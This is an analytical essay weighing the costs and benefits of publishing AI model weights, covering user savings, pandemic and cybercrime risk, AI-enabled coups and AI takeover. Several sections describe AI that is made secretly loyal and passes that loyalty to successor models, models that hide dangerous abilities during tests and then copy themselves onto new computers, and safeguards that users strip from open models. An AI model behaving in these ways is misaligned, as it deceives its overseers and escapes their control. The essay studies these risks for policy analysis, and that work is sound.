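Releasing a model's weights can limit what its developer charges, because anyone with the hardware can host the model. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but competitors can host its weights and undercut the new prices if those are well above cost. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies selling access to one DeepSeek model, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five sales channels, all charging the same price.

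### What users save

Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many models. Between May and September 2025, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones per token, the small chunk of text that providers charge by. Open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science, but handled only about 20% of the tokens. For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, then calculated what users would have saved by switching. The median saving was 70.6% of spending, which would come to $24.8 billion for 2025 in a market they estimate at $35.1 billion.

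This figure measures money that users could have saved but didn't, so it is not an estimate of B. The cheaper models were already public, and publishing another would not have made anyone switch. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models did save their users, by working out what those users would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The savings were between $350 million and $1.23 billion, or 1.0% to 3.5% of the market. They were small because few people used open models and because closed developers also sell cheap, small models.

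Both figures are rough. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and the study leaves out private copies and fine-tuned models, where open weights may matter most. Nagle and Yue also couldn't tell whether users had overlooked cheaper models that would have served them as well or had seen differences that test scores miss. Figures from Vercel, which runs a similar service, suggest that many users had good reasons for paying more. Switching models there takes one line of code, yet Anthropic collected 65% of the spending in July 2026 on 30% of the tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). If those customers were getting something better for the higher price, even the potential savings are less than $24.8 billion.

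Open models have become much more popular since 2025, though estimates of their share vary:

- Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of business spending by an investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter, puts open models at 19% of use and 4% of spending.
- On Vercel's service they handled 36% of tokens in July and 56% in August, as Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports.
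- Among business customers of the data company Databricks, their share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

Some of this use would have been possible without release. Vercel counts only four Chinese laboratories that serve their own models at scale, and they could have sold the same service while keeping the weights private.

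The 2025 estimate can be updated with prices from the Menlo survey. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed ones, and handle about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. If all those tokens would otherwise have cost the average closed price, open models would save users about $20 billion a year. This overstates the savings, because many users would instead choose a cheap closed model or do without. The survey's prices and shares imply total spending on tokens of about $108 billion a year. Applying Nagle and Yue's 1.0% to 3.5% to that total gives savings of roughly $1 billion to $4 billion a year from all open models.

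### Gains that only change hands

Open models might also force closed developers to charge less. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can set the price without winning market share. If open models kept closed models' prices 5% lower, customers spending about $104 billion a year on closed models would save about $5 billion, more than the direct savings.

Evidence for such an effect at the top of the market is weak so far. The average price per token on Vercel's service fell 13.6% in July, but Vercel found that the whole decline came from customers moving to cheaper models. Anthropic's prices rose from 3.4 times to 4.4 times the average of everyone else's.

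A price cut is also mostly a transfer from AI companies' shareholders to customers. The net gain comes from people who use more AI because it is cheaper. If a 5% price cut led to 5% more use, that gain would be only about $0.13 billion a year (half of 5% of 5% of $104 billion). Someone who cares more about customers than about shareholders can count more of the $5 billion that customers save, but should state that they are weighting the two groups differently.

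Lower revenue could also mean less investment in new models, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the model's owner, so companies that publish weights must be counting on later gains. If some open models are partly copies of closed ones, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, and part of what their users save is a cost to the developers of the closed models.

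### Benefits without a market price

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Fortune (2026) that cost and the ability to fine-tune drive demand for Chinese models. The American company Cursor, for example, built its coding product on one. But most AI developers still don't adapt models. Guancha (观察者网) reports that 10% of them trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners.

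Privacy is a clearer advantage of release, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model never has to send patient records to anyone. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) calls a closed provider's promises of confidentiality "parchment guarantees". Many customers seem to accept those promises, though. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, and closed providers include the usual compliance certificates by default.

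Some of the most appealing examples of local use don't depend on frontier models. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. A developer could withhold its largest model and still publish one like that.

Research is the hardest benefit to value. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some work on how models function requires direct access to the weights, though full replication also needs the training data and code. Nagle and Yue think the spread of knowledge and the use of open models as a base for fine-tuning may together be worth more than the savings they measured. Nobody has estimated the value of either.

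An estimate of $2 billion a year in measured savings is generous for a single successful release, because many of its users would otherwise have chosen another open model. If the unmeasured benefits were nine times the measured savings, B would be $20 billion a year.

### How many deaths the benefits could offset

Comparing these sums with deaths requires a value per life. The earlier assumption that a catastrophe with a million deaths costs $10 trillion implies $10 million each, roughly the figure that American regulators use. If an epidemic kills D people on average and each life is valued at v, the ordinary benefits offset an added annual epidemic risk of

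> B / (v × D)

Using Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, a benefit B of $2 billion offsets an added risk of 0.008 percentage points a year, or 200 expected deaths. If B is $20 billion, it offsets 0.08 points.

The biological estimates covered only epidemics that kill at least a million people. These are about half of all epidemics, so doubling the estimates gives the added chance of an epidemic of any size.

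| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added epidemic risk per year | 0.005 points | 0.125 points | 1.3 points |
| Expected added deaths per year | 125 | 3,100 | 32,000 |
| **B needed per year at $10 million a life** | $1.25 billion | $31 billion | $320 billion |
| **B needed per year at $1 million a life** | $0.13 billion | $3.1 billion | $32 billion |

If a life is valued at $10 million, $2 billion in benefits would outweigh the expected harm in the low case, but even $20 billion would not in the middle case. At $1 million a life, $20 billion would be enough in the middle case but not in the high case. A substitute doesn't change these comparisons if it shortens the duration of the risk and the benefits equally.

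Cybercrime alone could cancel B, even without counting biological harm. Even at the lower success rate, the extra crime from a model like Mythos Preview would cost about $5 billion a year, more than a $2 billion benefit.

### When a rare event holds most of the harm

Suppose someone is fairly relaxed about biological risk and assigns probabilities of 80% to the low case, 15% to the middle case and 5% to the high case. The most likely value of the B needed is then $1.25 billion a year, but the average is $22 billion, about three-quarters of which comes from the high case. If only the low and high cases were possible, the probability of the high case would have to be below about 1 in 430 for a B of $2 billion a year to be enough.

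A release can be a mistake and still look like a success. In the middle case, there is a 98.8% chance that it causes no epidemic in ten years, so people would usually see the savings and no harm to weigh against them.

The size of the worst epidemics matters just as much. If 1% of epidemics killed a billion people and the rest averaged 2.5 million deaths, the overall average would be about 12.5 million, and every figure for the required B would be five times as large.

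### Proven benefits and speculative harms

Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, rejects this way of counting. He argues that risk depends on confidence in the estimates as well as on probability and harm, and that governments should restrict open models only when the evidence "meets a minimum threshold of confidence". He says nobody would accept limits on groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm. He would accept outside testing before release, with findings shared with government institutes.

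Multiplying by a separate confidence factor would count the same doubt twice. Giving the high case a 5% probability already reduces its weight to a twentieth, so discounting it again for being speculative would understate the risk even if the 5% were exactly right.

Brooks's rule makes more sense as a defence against bad estimates. Anyone can invent an alarming number, and the most alarming ones get the most attention, so an estimate with little evidence behind it should change people's beliefs only slightly. The rule also works well for frequent harms such as fraud. If open models were causing a great deal of fraud, the losses should show up within a year or two, so finding no such losses by then would be some evidence that they aren't. A law that binds every developer may also last for decades, which is a reason to require better evidence for it than for one company's decision to delay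 one model.

But the same standard must apply to the benefits. The savings users have made are fairly well supported, while the $24.8 billion they might have saved is hypothetical. So is the "digital feudalism" that Brooks fears if a few firms control the best models. A rule that counts his speculative harm but excludes a pandemic is biased toward releasing the weights.

The opposing argument is that society can't wait for proof of a harm that might happen once and kill millions. The calculation for epidemics supports this. With the starting probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% above, ten years without an epidemic would lower the probability of the high case only from 5% to 4.4%. A government that waited for the record to settle the matter would therefore learn little unless an epidemic occurred.

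This argument becomes fanatical if the feared harm has no upper limit. It is also one-sided if it leaves out a lasting loss of freedom, which is just as hard to prove in advance.

People can find evidence of a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens if they look for its preconditions. The Active Site trial could have come out either way, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the risk if a future trial showed a large benefit from AI. A minimum standard of evidence is reasonable as long as a trial result like that could meet it before any epidemic occurs.

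The answer can change quickly, as Brooks's own evidence shows. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models gave malicious people "only negligible advantages". A year later GLM-5.3 was building working exploits, so his claim no longer holds for cybersecurity. The laboratory trial still gives it some support in biology.

### When B decides and when it hardly matters

When a model adds very little risk, its ordinary benefits determine whether releasing it does more good than harm. A release that adds a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic each year adds 2.5 expected deaths a year, which $25 million in annual benefits is enough to offset. A model that is no better at biology or hacking than the ones people can already download might easily provide that much benefit by working well in a neglected language or running on cheaper hardware.

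At the other extreme, where the harm is extinction, B hardly matters. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. Benefits of $2 billion a year would offset only a 1 in 40 million annual chance of extinction. The exact sum means little, because it is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year and what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk can't be extrapolated to the death of everyone. But at any plausible value per life, even a small change in the chance of extinction would outweigh ordinary savings.

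The same holds when release reduces the risk of a permanent loss. In the illustrative case, release lowered the chance of lasting power concentration over ten years by 0.5 percentage points. At a loss ratio of 10, that reduction is worth $500 billion, while ordinary benefits of $2 billion a year total $20 billion over the same period. Anyone who accepts those figures would favour release with or without the ordinary benefits, unless the risks of misuse or takeover were larger still.

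## Estimating whether closed control concentrates power and whether release prevents it

ΔC is the probability of lasting power concentration if the weights stay private, multiplied by the fraction of that probability that publishing them would remove. People often merge these two numbers, but someone can be very worried about concentration and still doubt that release would prevent it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier, but wants a well-funded research commons, "not openness at all costs".

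### How AI could help a small group seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and the possibility that these people will refuse is a check on any leader. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this check. All three assume AI well beyond that of 2025, able to outdo the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

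The simplest way to seize power with AI is to build AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces can plausibly claim that military robots should obey him, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. He might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of it.

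The loyalty could also be hidden. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at a company and answer to its chief executive. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including any that later design weapons for the army. In 2025 developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and took so much work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

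The third way is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to outmanoeuvre opponents, hack military systems or build weapons in secret. Access could narrow as rising costs push companies out of the race. It could also narrow within a company if executives insist on unrestricted use of the best model while AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise need it too. A big lead also makes hidden loyalties harder to detect, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

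Power could concentrate without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that if AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would lose its financial reason to look after its citizens. It also gives reasons why power might stay spread out, such as strong competition between AI companies. By its definition, even seizing the most powerful government would not count as extreme concentration, because no single institution makes all the important decisions. The estimates below use a lower threshold, lasting control of a major country such as the United States.

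### The chance of concentration

Few people have estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup, but Davidson has done so twice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview from July 2025, he put the chance of one in the United States at about 10% over 30 years, compared with around 2% from existing political trends alone. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an interview published the next month, he repeated the 10% estimate but called it "very made up". He reasoned that a coup needs perhaps two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. If each step has a 40% chance, the combined chance is 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president might try.

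If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over 30 years is about 3.5% over ten. But Davidson expects the danger to peak while governments and armies are handing work over to AI, and to fall afterwards if people build those systems to uphold the law. If the handover happens within ten years, most of the 10% risk falls within those years too. His forecast is also for the actual world, where open models exist, so if they help to prevent coups, the risk under closed control is somewhat higher than he estimates.

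A larger group of forecasters answered a related question in the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

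These two answers are consistent with each other. If each of the eight democracies had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be a 25% chance that at least two would do so and a 6% chance that at least three would. The real chances are surely neither equal nor independent, but 12% is a reasonable average and is not far from Davidson's figure for the United States.

Backsliding is only a proxy for power concentration, and it probably overstates the risk. A country can count as authoritarian while its generals, courts and business owners still limit what the leader can do, and it may later become a democracy again. Davidson thinks present AI could already support considerable surveillance and censorship, but that one person's complete control would require far more powerful systems. But the index could also miss a company that came to dominate a country while elections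 continued as before. The published forecasts also don't compare a world with open weights to one without them, so they can't show how much release would help.

The panel also forecast catastrophes caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

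The 5% here and the 25% for backsliding do not show that tyranny is the bigger danger. The catastrophe figures cover misuse, accidents and AI takeover together, and are for a death toll hundreds of times the million assumed for a misuse catastrophe. More importantly, neither the 5% nor the 25% measures how much a release would change the risk.

### What a downloaded copy adds to controlled access

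Controlled access already partly protects the public against exclusive access, because anyone can pay to use the model. A downloaded copy also protects against someone taking the model away, watching how people use it, or quietly changing it.

A government can easily cut off access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

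The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

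This is strong evidence that closed systems give the state a point of control. The government used one letter to cut off a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which it could not have done to copies of Kimi K3. It is much weaker evidence that a government would use this control to entrench itself. The order lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic objected publicly, and its other models stayed available. Officials would also have had to keep the models for themselves to gain exclusive access. People who worry about misuse want governments to have this kind of control. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

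The same power can also stop a developer from publishing weights at all. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. Open weights therefore protect people only if a developer publishes them before a government decides to block their release.

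Privacy from the provider matters too. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a sensible defence against hackers, but an opposition party planning a legal challenge might not want its strategy recorded on a company's servers. A provider could also give some customers worse answers than others. Forethought warns that secretly loyal AI might mislead its master's opponents. Someone who controls a hosted model could introduce that behaviour at any time, while a downloaded copy would have it only if it was there when the weights were published.

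### Which routes release would block

Publishing weights would do little to counter AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If the army has robots that obey the president, his opponents gain little from being able to download a language model. Release might even help the president. Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to refuse to assist with coups and to put limits in their government contracts. A president who disliked those terms could instead take an open model and train the refusals out of it.

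Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it for hidden loyalties. But the dangerous loyalty might be in a system that the company uses only internally or sells only to the army. Auditors would also have a much better chance of finding it with the training data and code than with the weights alone. Davidson suggests that instead of publishing their weights, companies could deposit copies in a secure place, where investigators could test them years later with better methods. A digital fingerprint would show whether the deposited copy matched the one in use.

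Davidson also thinks that two separate companies would provide much of the protection against hidden loyalties. Each could audit the other's models, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot while the other company's AI could shut the robot down. An open model could be another independent check, but it would add less to a market with several strong companies than to a monopoly.

Releasing weights helps most with the problem of exclusive access to AI capabilities. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. It recommends sharing AI that is good at strategy with the public where possible, but keeping military capabilities under government oversight and giving hacking capabilities to defenders first. A general-purpose open model can't be shared selectively in this way, since the same weights may be good at all three.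 Davidson lists the gap between the top laboratories and open models among the indicators he would watch for coup risk, which makes sense if opponents can use an open model to counter a leader's plans.

### Why an open copy may not be enough

Opponents would usually have an older model than the people they were trying to stop, and those people might also have unreleased models. A lag of several months may be tolerable when AI progresses at an ordinary rate, but Forethought warns that it could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can, so they can't close the gap by themselves. Open weights therefore protect better against dependence on a company than against a company whose lead is growing quickly.

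Hardware is another limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* records that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. But AMD ran it on eight of its own chips, and vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, gives a two-server configuration in its guide *Kimi K3* (2026). A newspaper or political party could rent that much hardware, though few households could buy it.

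Renting hardware creates a new point of control, because a government could order the data centre to cut off a customer. Commey therefore considers a user to have effective access to a model like K3 only when they have the necessary hardware as well as the weights.

Even people who can run the model may not be able to run enough copies of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems are as efficient as the brain. An opposition group with the same weights that could afford only a hundred copies would have far less power. Forethought therefore warns that sharing a model may not prevent exclusive access if a few people still control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

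### How release could help concentrate power

Authoritarian governments can download open models too. CSET thinks open models may reduce concentration in the AI industry, but lists their use by America's adversaries among the main risks. For someone who, like Amodei, considers authoritarian AI a greater danger than misuse, this could turn ΔC negative.

How much an American release would help those governments depends on what they already have. They can download Chinese models, which may be good enough for much of the surveillance they want. Davidson expects China to develop powerful AI eventually and sell it to other autocracies, so withholding American models might only delay their access. An American release would help them more if it offered something they couldn't get from China, such as a large advance in weapons research.

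Release could also leave fewer companies at the frontier. If open models took revenue from the weaker closed developers, the strongest might end up without a serious rival. This looks like a minor concern for now, because open models have had little visible effect on the leading closed companies' prices. It would matter more if the cost of staying at the frontier kept rising.

### Other ways to share access

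Forethought prefers to counter exclusive access by sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent groups, including auditors, government institutes and legislators from all major parties. It also wants legislative committees and courts to oversee any centralised national AI project. The table compares these remedies with release. The last two columns are judgements.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Could a leader undo it? | Does it make misuse easier? |
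|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI from several suppliers | Hidden loyalties | Yes, by changing suppliers | Hardly |
| Audits of weights, data and code | Hidden loyalties | Yes, unless the law protects them | Hardly |
| Access for legislators, courts and auditors | Exclusive access | Yes, by cutting them off | Slightly |
| Published weights | Exclusive access | Not for copies already downloaded | Yes |

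If the aim is to stop one group from monopolising a dangerous capability, sharing it with a few hundred trusted people achieves much of what publishing it would, with far less risk of helping a terrorist. Davidson thinks the best arrangement would probably be several competing AI projects under careful regulation. The more of these measures a country adopts, the less release can further reduce the risk of concentrated power.

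The case for release is strongest when these institutions fail. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes while taking control, whereas nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But a leader who had shut out the legislature and the courts might also be able to seize the data centres. Published weights are therefore a useful safeguard mainly before that happens, while opponents can still get hardware and act on what they learn.

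### Low, middle and high estimates of ΔC

For a model that is clearly better than any open one, and that would have no open substitute for ten years, ΔC is

> chance of concentration under closed control × share that depends on exclusive access × share of that which release would prevent

All the inputs in the table are judgements. The last share is net of any help that release gives to people trying to seize power.

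| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of concentration within ten years | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Share that depends on exclusive access | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Net share of that which release would prevent | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| **ΔC if no comparable open model appears for ten years** | 0.005 points | 0.25 points | 3.4 points |
| **ΔC if one appears in six months** | 0.0003 points | 0.013 points | 0.17 points |

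The low estimate for the chance of concentration is a little above Davidson's estimate without AI, which comes to about 0.7% over ten years. The middle estimate lies between the 3.5% that a constant yearly risk implies and the full 10%. The high estimate is close to the 16% from his two uncertain steps. Nobody has measured either of the other inputs. The middle estimate of 10% for the last input reflects the lag, the shortage of hardware and the existence of other remedies. If release helps would-be rulers more than their opponents, this input is negative, and so is ΔC.

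The high estimate combines a high chance of concentration with a large share of risk that release could prevent, and these assumptions are in tension. Concentration is most likely if one company or government gets a huge lead, but that is also when an open model several months behind would help least. If the chance of concentration is 15% but release can prevent only 2% of the exclusive-access risk, ΔC is 0.23 points, slightly below the middle estimate. ΔC reaches the full 3.4 points only if the main danger is that leaders cut off access to AI, and the models people have already downloaded remain good enough to help them resist.

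Someone who assigns 80% probability to the middle case and 10% each to the low and high cases should use a mean of about 0.54 points over ten years. More than half of that comes from the high case. None of these figures includes the possibility that a misuse catastrophe leads to permanent emergency rule. Including it would reduce ΔC further.

The six-month figures assume the danger is spread evenly over the ten years. If it all fell within two years, and the developer published its model during that period, six months of wider access would cover a quarter of the danger, and the middle estimate would rise from 0.013 points to about 0.06. But a developer can use the higher figure only if it has good reason to think the dangerous period has begun. If the period is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years, the average is still about 0.013.

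## Adding the risk of AI takeover

The remaining input is ΔA, the change that release makes to the probability of AI takeover. Even its sign is uncertain, and a small change could outweigh all the other terms.

In June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighed this effect against deaths from biological weapons. Anthropic had just announced that it couldn't rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that publishing the weights of such a model would kill many people in expectation, but would probably save more by making takeover less likely.

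### How release could make takeover less likely

Safety researchers outside the AI companies can fine-tune a downloaded model however they like, use a version that never refuses, and study the numbers inside the model as it works. APIs rarely allow this. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* calls open source key to progress on interpretability, the study of what those numbers mean.

Greenblatt also expects open models to make more people aware of what AI can do and how it could go wrong. This seems a weaker reason for release, since people can learn what a closed model can do by using it. Closed models also cause alarming incidents, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

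The evidence on how much safety research depends on large open models is mostly anecdotal. A reader replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models, and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Another comment pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to somewhat bigger ones. If most safety research uses small models, releasing only small models would be enough for most of it. But some questions, such as whether strong models hide their abilities during tests, can only be studied with strong models.

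Better access to closed models could replace some of this benefit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried a form of this access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of this information could not have been learned from a model's weights.

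However, METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Special access therefore seems better for finding out what a company is doing, while open weights are better for experiments anyone can repeat. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

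### How release could make takeover more likely

Outside researchers can use a released model to advance AI in general as well as to make it safer, and Greenblatt thinks this is probably bad on balance. AI systems already do some of this work. Import AI (2026) describes Locus, a system from the startup Intology that tries to improve open-weight models by training them further. It outperformed every leading AI agent on a benchmark of this task and beat the human baseline when given huge amounts of computing power.

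A released model's design, or patterns in its outputs, can also reveal how the developer built it. Greenblatt would oppose a release that leaked a substantial advance rivals didn't know about. He didn't consider this concern decisive in 2025, because most AI companies leaked so much anyway. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that it takes such leaks seriously.

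Copies that nobody oversees are the most direct danger. One of Greenblatt's readers worried about a model that hides its dangerous abilities during the company's tests, gets published, and then spreads by itself. If the model were closed, a company that discovered this could shut it down. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the guardrails companies use to prevent loss of control offer little or no defence in open models, because users can remove them.

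Release might also slow AI development. Greenblatt suggests, more speculatively, that free models could reduce the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) doubts that free substitutes pose much threat to frontier developers as long as customers will pay extra for the best models. Pricing evidence so far supports this, since Anthropic's prices rose relative to everyone else's as open models spread.

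### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt compares a world with open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons to one where all such models are closed and have good safeguards. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he guesses that the open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. That gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. His total is about 100,000 because he also accounts for worse pandemics and the possibility that early attacks inspire others.

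This is about three times the 32,000 deaths a year in the high biological estimate, partly because Greenblatt assumes that the model is capable enough and that safeguards on closed models mostly work.

He values a life at between $1 million and $10 million, so the deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To match that, open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model through a service, and he doubts that they would. If the release had no effect on later risks, he would consider it harmful.

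The later risks change his conclusion because he thinks they are large. He puts the probability of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. He doesn't calculate how much a release would reduce these figures, but he judges that the safety research and public awareness it prompts would probably reduce them enough to outweigh the deaths from biological weapons. If he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks well, he wouldn't think the release was worth those deaths.

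Greenblatt still wouldn't campaign for such a release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks a company would be acting unilaterally and aggressively by making one, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, made the decision. But he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either, because they would be putting a lot of effort into opposing something that probably helps them.

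These positions are compatible for anyone who thinks that consent matters as well as the expected number of deaths.

Greenblatt does not appear to have published a revised verdict on open weights since then.

### What the verdict requires

Greenblatt's figures imply how large the effect on takeover has to be, although he doesn't do this sum. If 20% of 8.2 billion people die in expectation, that is 1.64 billion deaths. Preventing 100,000 of them takes a reduction of

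> 100,000 / 1,640,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 16,400

So if a year of open access cuts the later risk by about one part in 16,000, it offsets that year's deaths from biological weapons. If the 20% comes entirely from takeover, the release has to lower the 30% probability of takeover by only about 0.0018 percentage points.

If release instead raises the risk by the same amount, it adds 100,000 deaths to those from biological weapons. If it changes the risk by one part in 1,000, it prevents or causes about 1.6 million deaths, and tripling the estimate of biological deaths wouldn't change whether release does more good than harm. On these figures, the sign of ΔA matters much more than the size of ΔM.

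People who think takeover is less likely need a larger proportional effect. The table keeps Greenblatt's implied assumption that a takeover would kill two-thirds of humanity.

| Probability of takeover | Expected deaths | Reduction that offsets 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.64 billion | 1 part in 16,400 |
| 5% | 270 million | 1 part in 2,700 |
| 1% | 55 million | 1 part in 550 |

All three reductions are 0.0018 percentage points. A high probability of takeover therefore supports release only if release removes a roughly fixed share of the risk, so that a larger risk means a larger reduction.

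The result also depends on how bad a takeover would be. Counting only deaths, Greenblatt's figures make it about 5,500 times as bad as a misuse catastrophe that kills a million people. The earlier illustrative case used a ratio of 20. At that ratio, releasing a model would have to lower the probability of takeover by 0.5 percentage points to offset 100,000 deaths, and it is much harder to believe that one model would have that large an effect. But a ratio of 20 is hard to defend for a takeover that kills most people, and Greenblatt also counts the loss of human influence over the future.

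### Whether anyone can estimate so small an effect

Cutting the risk of takeover by one part in 16,400 seems easy. If all technical safety research together will cut that risk by a tenth, a release has to add only about 0.06% to the useful research.

The same calculation can also count against release. Suppose that powerful AI arriving a month earlier would raise the risk by 1%, because people would have less time to prepare. If release brought it forward by about four and a half hours, that would cancel the benefit. Both suppositions are invented, but they show that the answer can depend on effects nobody could measure, such as a 0.06% increase in useful research or a change of a few hours in when powerful AI arrives.

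ΔA is the difference between two effects that nobody knows well, and each could easily be much larger than one part in 16,400. The answer then depends on how confident someone is about the sign of ΔA. The table assumes that release either lowers or raises the later risk by one part in 1,000, and combines that effect with 100,000 deaths from biological weapons.

| Confidence that release lowers the risk | Expected deaths added or prevented overall |
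|---|---|
| 40% | 430,000 added |
| 50% | 100,000 added |
| 53% | About none |
| 60% | 230,000 prevented |

Someone who is 53% confident should be indifferent, and few people could explain why they are 53% confident rather than 47%. If the effect either way is only one part in 10,000, the point of indifference is about 80% confidence.

The calculation shows that someone with Greenblatt's view of takeover can't decide whether release is good by studying biological weapons alone. It doesn't establish that release is good, and Greenblatt himself calls the benefit uncertain. Better evidence about ΔA would require studying its causes, for example by finding out which safety results needed a large open model and how often frontier laboratories adopt ideas from people who build on one.

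### The capability levels that would change Greenblatt's mind

Greenblatt expects release to become harmful once models can do either of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast;
- replicate and adapt on their own, meaning that they can copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running without human help.

He also thinks release probably becomes harmful once models can greatly accelerate research on biological weapons, though he is less certain about this. But he might favour releasing highly capable models if people had basically solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

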